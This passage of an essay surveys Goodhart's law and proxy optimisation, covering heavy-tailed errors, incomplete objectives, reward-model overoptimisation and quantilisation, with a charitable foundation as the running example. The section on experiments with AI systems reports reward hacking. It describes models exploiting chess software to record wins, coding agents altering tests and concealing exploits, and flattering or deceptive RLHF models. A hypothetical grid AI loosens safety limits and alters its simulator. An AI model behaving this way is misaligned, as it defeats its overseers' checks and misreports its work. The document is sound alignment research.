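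Even a low rate of reversal would matter over longer periods. Suppose an effect has a 10% chance of changing sign in each twenty-year period, independently of earlier periods. The chance that it has its original sign is 90% after twenty years, 66% after a century and 55% after two centuries. The foundation could estimate the 10% figure from past programmes, but it would have to assume that the same rate applied to later centuries.

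## What hard optimisation does to a proxy

Researchers usually test a proxy on programmes that nobody designed to maximise it. An agent that maximises the proxy searches the available actions for the one that scores best. A proxy that predicts the goal well among ordinary programmes may predict it badly among the actions that such a search selects.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a simpler version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version of Goodhart's law explains why optimising a proxy breaks its link to the goal, or how much optimisation it takes to do so.

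### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the regressional type, an agent that selects for a high proxy score selects for the proxy's error as well as for the goal. This selection for error also causes the optimiser's curse, and it happens with every imperfect proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It treats this type as the easiest to deal with, because an agent can use Bayes' rule to correct for the expected error.

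The extremal type arises when the search goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed the link between the proxy and the goal. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so a relationship between readings and storm damage that holds in ordinary weather can fail in a hurricane. This failure would not show up in data from ordinary weather.

In the causal type, the agent changes the score without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise her pupils' marks by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. This can also produce the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the patient.

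The adversarial type involves people with goals of their own. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. If the foundation paid clinics for reporting fewer malaria deaths, some might record malaria deaths under another cause. But the foundation could run into the other three types even if everyone it dealt with were honest.

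### Light and heavy tails

How far selection helps depends largely on how often the score contains a very large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write an option's score as

M = G + e,

where G is how well the option serves the goal and e is the error. They study how M and G are related among the top-scoring options as the agent becomes more selective.

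A distribution has light tails if extreme values are very rare. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one value in three million lies more than five standard deviations above the mean. A distribution has heavy tails if values become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. Under a power law, for instance, an error twice as large might be a quarter as common.

Suppose an agent picks the option with the highest score, and the options' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the light-tailed case, every score has an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. In the heavy-tailed case, 999 scores in 1,000 are exact and the other is far too high. These rare errors vary so much in size that the agent picks the option with the largest error, whatever its true value.

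| Options searched | Winner's average true value, light-tailed errors | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With light-tailed errors, the top-scoring option's true value is on average only half its score, but it keeps rising as the agent considers more options. With heavy-tailed errors, a wider search helps only while it is unlikely to include an inflated score. The winner's average true value peaks at about 2.3, with roughly 150 options, and then falls back to 0, the average for a random pick. The agent would do even worse if inflated scores tended to belong to bad options. If those options averaged −3, the winner's true value would average about −0.7 with 1,000 options and −3 with 10,000.

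El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for several distributions. When the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation between M and G among the top options goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If G is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, the average value of G rises to about 0.81 and stays there, however selective the agent becomes. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless. In the strong form, which occurs if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, further optimisation is harmful. In the worst case they construct, the error has the thickest tail where G is lowest, and the expected value of G falls without limit. This can happen even if the error averages zero and has a small variance at every value of G.

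They also suggest how selective an agent can safely be. If *ρ* is the correlation between M and G across all options, then with heavy-tailed errors it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the options than

√(1/*ρ*² − 1).

A correlation of 0.99 would therefore let an agent narrow its options to the top 14%, and narrowing them to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, the rough limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about one option in 50 billion. So two proxies with the same correlation can differ enormously in how hard an agent can optimise them. A validation study with a few hundred cases might easily contain none of the rare errors that cause this difference.

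The error may also depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, G still rises without limit as the agent becomes more selective. They call this case benign. The score no longer distinguishes well among the top options, but all of them are very good. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly where G is low. If the smallest error is 1 and the agent keeps only options that score above some high threshold *t*, the average value of G is about

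1/*t*^(*b* − 1),

where *b* is larger when the tail is lighter. At a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 if *b* is 3 and 0.001 if *b* is 4. Here a lighter tail makes the result worse, so an agent can't judge a proxy by the thickness of the tail alone.

The foundation has to apply these results with care if its proxy is the measured effects, *m*, and its goal is the total, V = *m* + *r*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the proxy's error, here −*r*, is independent of the goal, which suits a noisy measurement. But if *r* is instead independent of *m*, each extra unit of *m* adds one unit to the expected total, however hard the foundation searches and however large *r* may be. Even huge unforeseen effects therefore don't make the proxy harmful by themselves. It becomes harmful if the options with the highest *m* tend to have a low *r*, which can happen when resources are scarce.

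### When resources are limited

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system whose designers care about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in its goal. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up resources. In their main example, the designers of an online platform care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

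Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The system uses up the spare capacity and then takes attention away from diversity and well-being. If it changes the attributes evenly, the total climbs to its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the system's own score is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

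Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute slightly and improve its score by using the freed resources on something in its goal. The incomplete goal is enough to cause this, whereas in the multitask model a worker neglects unmeasured tasks because of how her employer pays her. They also prove that the loss can become as large as you like if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low minimum.

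The proof assumes that raising one attribute always leaves fewer resources for the rest, which is not true of every omitted effect. Good clinics might make a net campaign more effective, for example because nurses remind families to use the nets. A foundation that maximised the number of deaths its nets prevented would then have a reason to support clinics, even though its proxy did not include them.

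### Neth's revision

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the same model to ask when maximising a proxy eventually lowers the real goal, which he calls proxy failure. His example has two features, such as happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), neither of which can fall below zero. The goal is *x* + *y*, and limited resources impose the constraint

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

The best possible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the agent can measure only happiness, it will maximise *x* and end with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero.

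Whether this counts as a failure depends on where the agent starts. From (3, 3), the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, though it may rise at first, because the agent can increase *x* to about 3.58 before it has to give up any beauty. From (2, 2), the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, so maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases, because it shows only that the agent would do great harm if beauty could fall low enough. Neth finds their condition too strict in another way, because it rules out any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail for such goals too.

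He proposes two replacements. **Minimal Balance** holds if, in every state where the goal is as high as resources allow, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. The agent then cannot reach the best state by maximising the proxy, because doing so drives every omitted feature to its minimum. **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the agent starts, whereas Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

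In the same example, maximising *x* instead of the real goal loses about 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.4 units. If measuring beauty would use up less than that, the agent should measure it. If it would use up more, the agent may do better with the proxy, or with leaving things as they are.

Neth defends Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well rounded, so that sacrificing everything we can't measure would make it worse. This is plausible for an agent powerful enough to reallocate a country's resources, but it hardly applies to a foundation with one grant, which could not reduce every clinic to the worst possible state. Neth's results also concern the eventual outcome of optimisation, and he notes that they do not show how quickly the harm arrives.

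### Broad and narrow goals

Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to apply decision theory to a complex goal. A broad utility function takes account of everything that matters, but nobody can write it down or calculate with it. A narrow one, such as income or deaths averted, is easy to use but leaves things out, so an agent that keeps maximising it may eventually do harm. He concludes that consequentialist decision procedures, including cost-benefit analysis and the metrics of effective altruists, are often self-defeating in the long run.

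Having coherent preferences doesn't help someone choose a good goal. Some decision theorists would argue that an agent doesn't have to write down a utility function, because it behaves as though it were maximising one if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. But these axioms don't restrict what the agent wants. As Neth points out, an AI system with perfectly coherent preferences could still kill everyone.

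The dilemma concerns how agents decide, so total welfare could still be the right criterion. It also matters little when the proxy is optimised only weakly. A donor who uses deaths averted to choose among a dozen established charities is not driving anything to its minimum, whereas a government that reorganised its whole health service around that figure might do this to something the figure leaves out.

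### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much an agent's goal must convey about its designer's preferences before the agent can safely maximise it. In their model, the designer's real preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent knows how its environment works and maximises a fixed proxy, which scores outcomes but not the actions that lead to them.

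They define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One acts without information about the world or about anyone's preferences, and will probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary goal, so it could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the second robot's results would be far worse than the first's, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

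Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so the software still passes, which creates a serious risk of a large blackout. The designers could correct this fault once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance.

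Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the real preferences if the result is to be safe:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))].

T is the safety threshold. B is the average result of maximising the best goal someone could choose without any information, plus half the standard deviation of that result. A capable agent trying to bring about a particular outcome has an average probability of success across possible environments, and *p* is the highest such probability for any single outcome.

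Suppose T is 0.5, B is 0.001 and *p* is one in a billion. The expression in square brackets is then about 4, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A designer could supply that much, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives because any given outcome is unlikely to be attainable. However, the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much information it takes to describe one in full. If many outcomes are safe, identifying one takes much less information, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

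The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Real preferences generalise much more widely, since someone who objects to a famine in one country will object to a famine in another. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a proxy could be dangerous under certain conditions than that every practical proxy is dangerous.

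Marklund and colleagues also report a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Suppose the agent starts with a range of policies that all looked equally good before anyone had any information, then multiplies each policy's probability by a factor proportional to *e*^(*λ* × score). Here *λ* measures optimisation pressure. When *λ* is zero, the agent picks at random, and as *λ* grows, it becomes almost certain to pick the policy with the highest score.

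For example, suppose there are 1,000 policies. Five hundred score 0 on the proxy and add nothing to welfare, and 499 score 1 and add 1. The last one scores 3 by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, but it reduces welfare by 10.

| Optimisation pressure, *λ* | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −3.8 |
| Unlimited | −10 |

A little pressure helps because it raises the chance of choosing one of the 499 good policies while the harmful one is still unlikely. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits a designer can supply, some combination of proxy and pressure will do better than acting without information, provided that some of the starting policies may be better than others. The proof doesn't give an agent a way to find that combination. In the example, you would need to know what the policies were really worth to tell that 1 was a better setting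 than 3.

### Experiments with AI systems

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model with a reward model, another AI system that predicts how people would rate each answer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, which is expensive to collect. In the experiment, a fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. The researchers trained proxy reward models on its ratings, so they could compare the proxy and gold scores at every stage of optimisation.

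As they optimised harder for the proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the improvement in the gold score followed the formula

*d* × (*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones. The improvement is greatest when *d* is *α*/(2*β*), and it disappears at twice that distance. The researchers could estimate *α* and *β* only because they had the gold score.

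They also described how the causal type of Goodhart's law could arise. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for a high score would then produce longer answers that are no better. They did not expect to see the adversarial type, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might fail for more capable systems.

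Later models did find ways around their instructions, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe an experiment in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had to beat a chess engine. When the models judged the engine too strong to beat, they often exploited flaws in the software so that it recorded a win. Neth points to 2025 research in which language models exploited flaws in coding and problem-solving tasks and concealed it. He also argues that models trained on human feedback can become flattering and deceptive because users like it. Marklund and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench*, a 2026 paper by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini on coding agents that modify the tests meant to check their work.

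These results show that capable systems can find the gap between a score and its purpose without anyone pointing it out, but not that the gap usually leads to great harm. Marklund and colleagues describe most of the examples in earlier research as benign, and say that developers can typically correct the objective. In these cases, researchers could also check whether the real goal had been met without relying on the score. Anyone can inspect a chess game for illegal moves or compare a program with its specification, but there is no comparable check on an agent that claims to have increased total welfare.

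### Combining or changing proxies

An agent can protect itself against some errors by using several proxies. In the heavy-tailed example, suppose each option has two scores with independent errors, and the agent ranks the options by the lower of the two. Errors can now put an option on top only if they inflate both its scores, which happens to one option in a million. With 10,000 options, the true value of the top-ranked option averages about 3.8 instead of 0.

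Combining measures helps little unless their errors are independent. Deaths averted and years of healthy life might both omit the loss of nurses from local clinics, and both would then overrate the same programmes. Adding more measures doesn't help with a feature that none of them covers, and Neth makes a similar point about omitted features.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources this uses. Suppose an agent maximising *x* in Neth's example has reached (4, 2), where resources have run out. Another unit of resources would add four times as much value through beauty as through happiness, so the designer should switch the reward from happiness to beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the designer keeps trading the least sensitive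 attribute for the most sensitive one and holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

But Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and knowing how much each one matters, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Protecting the omitted attributes raises a similar difficulty. An agent that started from (3, 3) and kept beauty fixed at 3 could raise the total to about 6.58, close to the maximum, but it would have to know that beauty mattered and be able to tell when beauty was declining. The foundation could protect staffing at local clinics in this way, but it could not protect something it had never thought of.

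### Stopping early

Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", needs less information. The agent maximises its best available proxy, stops when progress on the real goal starts to reverse, and looks for a better proxy before continuing. It doesn't have to measure the goal exactly, only to know whether it is getting closer to the goal or further away.

This is reasonable advice for a health ministry that can watch its clinics. It works less well if the harm appears late or if something else also affects the goal. A drought might lower welfare even though a programme was helping, and the agent would stop for the wrong reason. The difficulty is much greater for total welfare, because an agent that cannot observe most of the total can't tell when the total has begun to fall.

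Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find a proxy's breaking point in advance, because doing so would require a mathematical description of the real goal. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Without knowing the breaking point, however, developers cannot be sure that a given limit is low enough. Maier and colleagues also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for such systems, since the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. The mathematical results cover only particular distributions, so this default is a judgement.

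### Staying close to familiar options

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016. A quantilising agent takes a range of ordinary options, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. It does not need to notice when the goal is falling. In the heavy-tailed example with 10,000 options, about ten have inflated scores, so an agent that picks at random from the top 100 gets an uninflated option about 90% of the time. Its result is worth about 2.4 on average, compared with 0 for an agent that picks the top-scoring option.

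The method also limits expected harm, because it makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely as it would be if the agent picked at random from the whole range. If ordinary options do 0.01 units of harm on average, picking at random from the top 1% does at most 1 unit on average. *Embedded Agency* also favours moderation, because typical options avoid the extremal type of Goodhart's law and hard optimisation leaves the typical range.

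This caution leads to worse results when the proxy is reliable. With light-tailed errors, picking from the top 100 of 10,000 options yields about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.7 for picking the highest-scoring option. To choose *q* well, the agent would need to know how often large errors occur, and it usually doesn't.

AI developers more often keep a system close to familiar behaviour by subtracting from its score a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from the original model's. This restrains the system in the same way as a low *λ* in Goldilocks' law. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that this method can fail if the scores have heavy tails. A system may behave normally almost all the time but, very rarely, do something with an enormous score. Its average score is then high and its penalty small, although it has achieved little of what its designers wanted. Quantilisation guards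 against this better because it caps how much more likely any single option can become.

The foundation could use quantilisation by listing programmes that charities have already run and picking at random from the top tenth by deaths averted. This would make it less likely to fund a programme whose score came from a rare mistake or an untested extreme. It would not protect against an unknown harm that all the listed programmes share, such as a bad effect through population growth, because quantilisation limits harm only relative to what those programmes already do.
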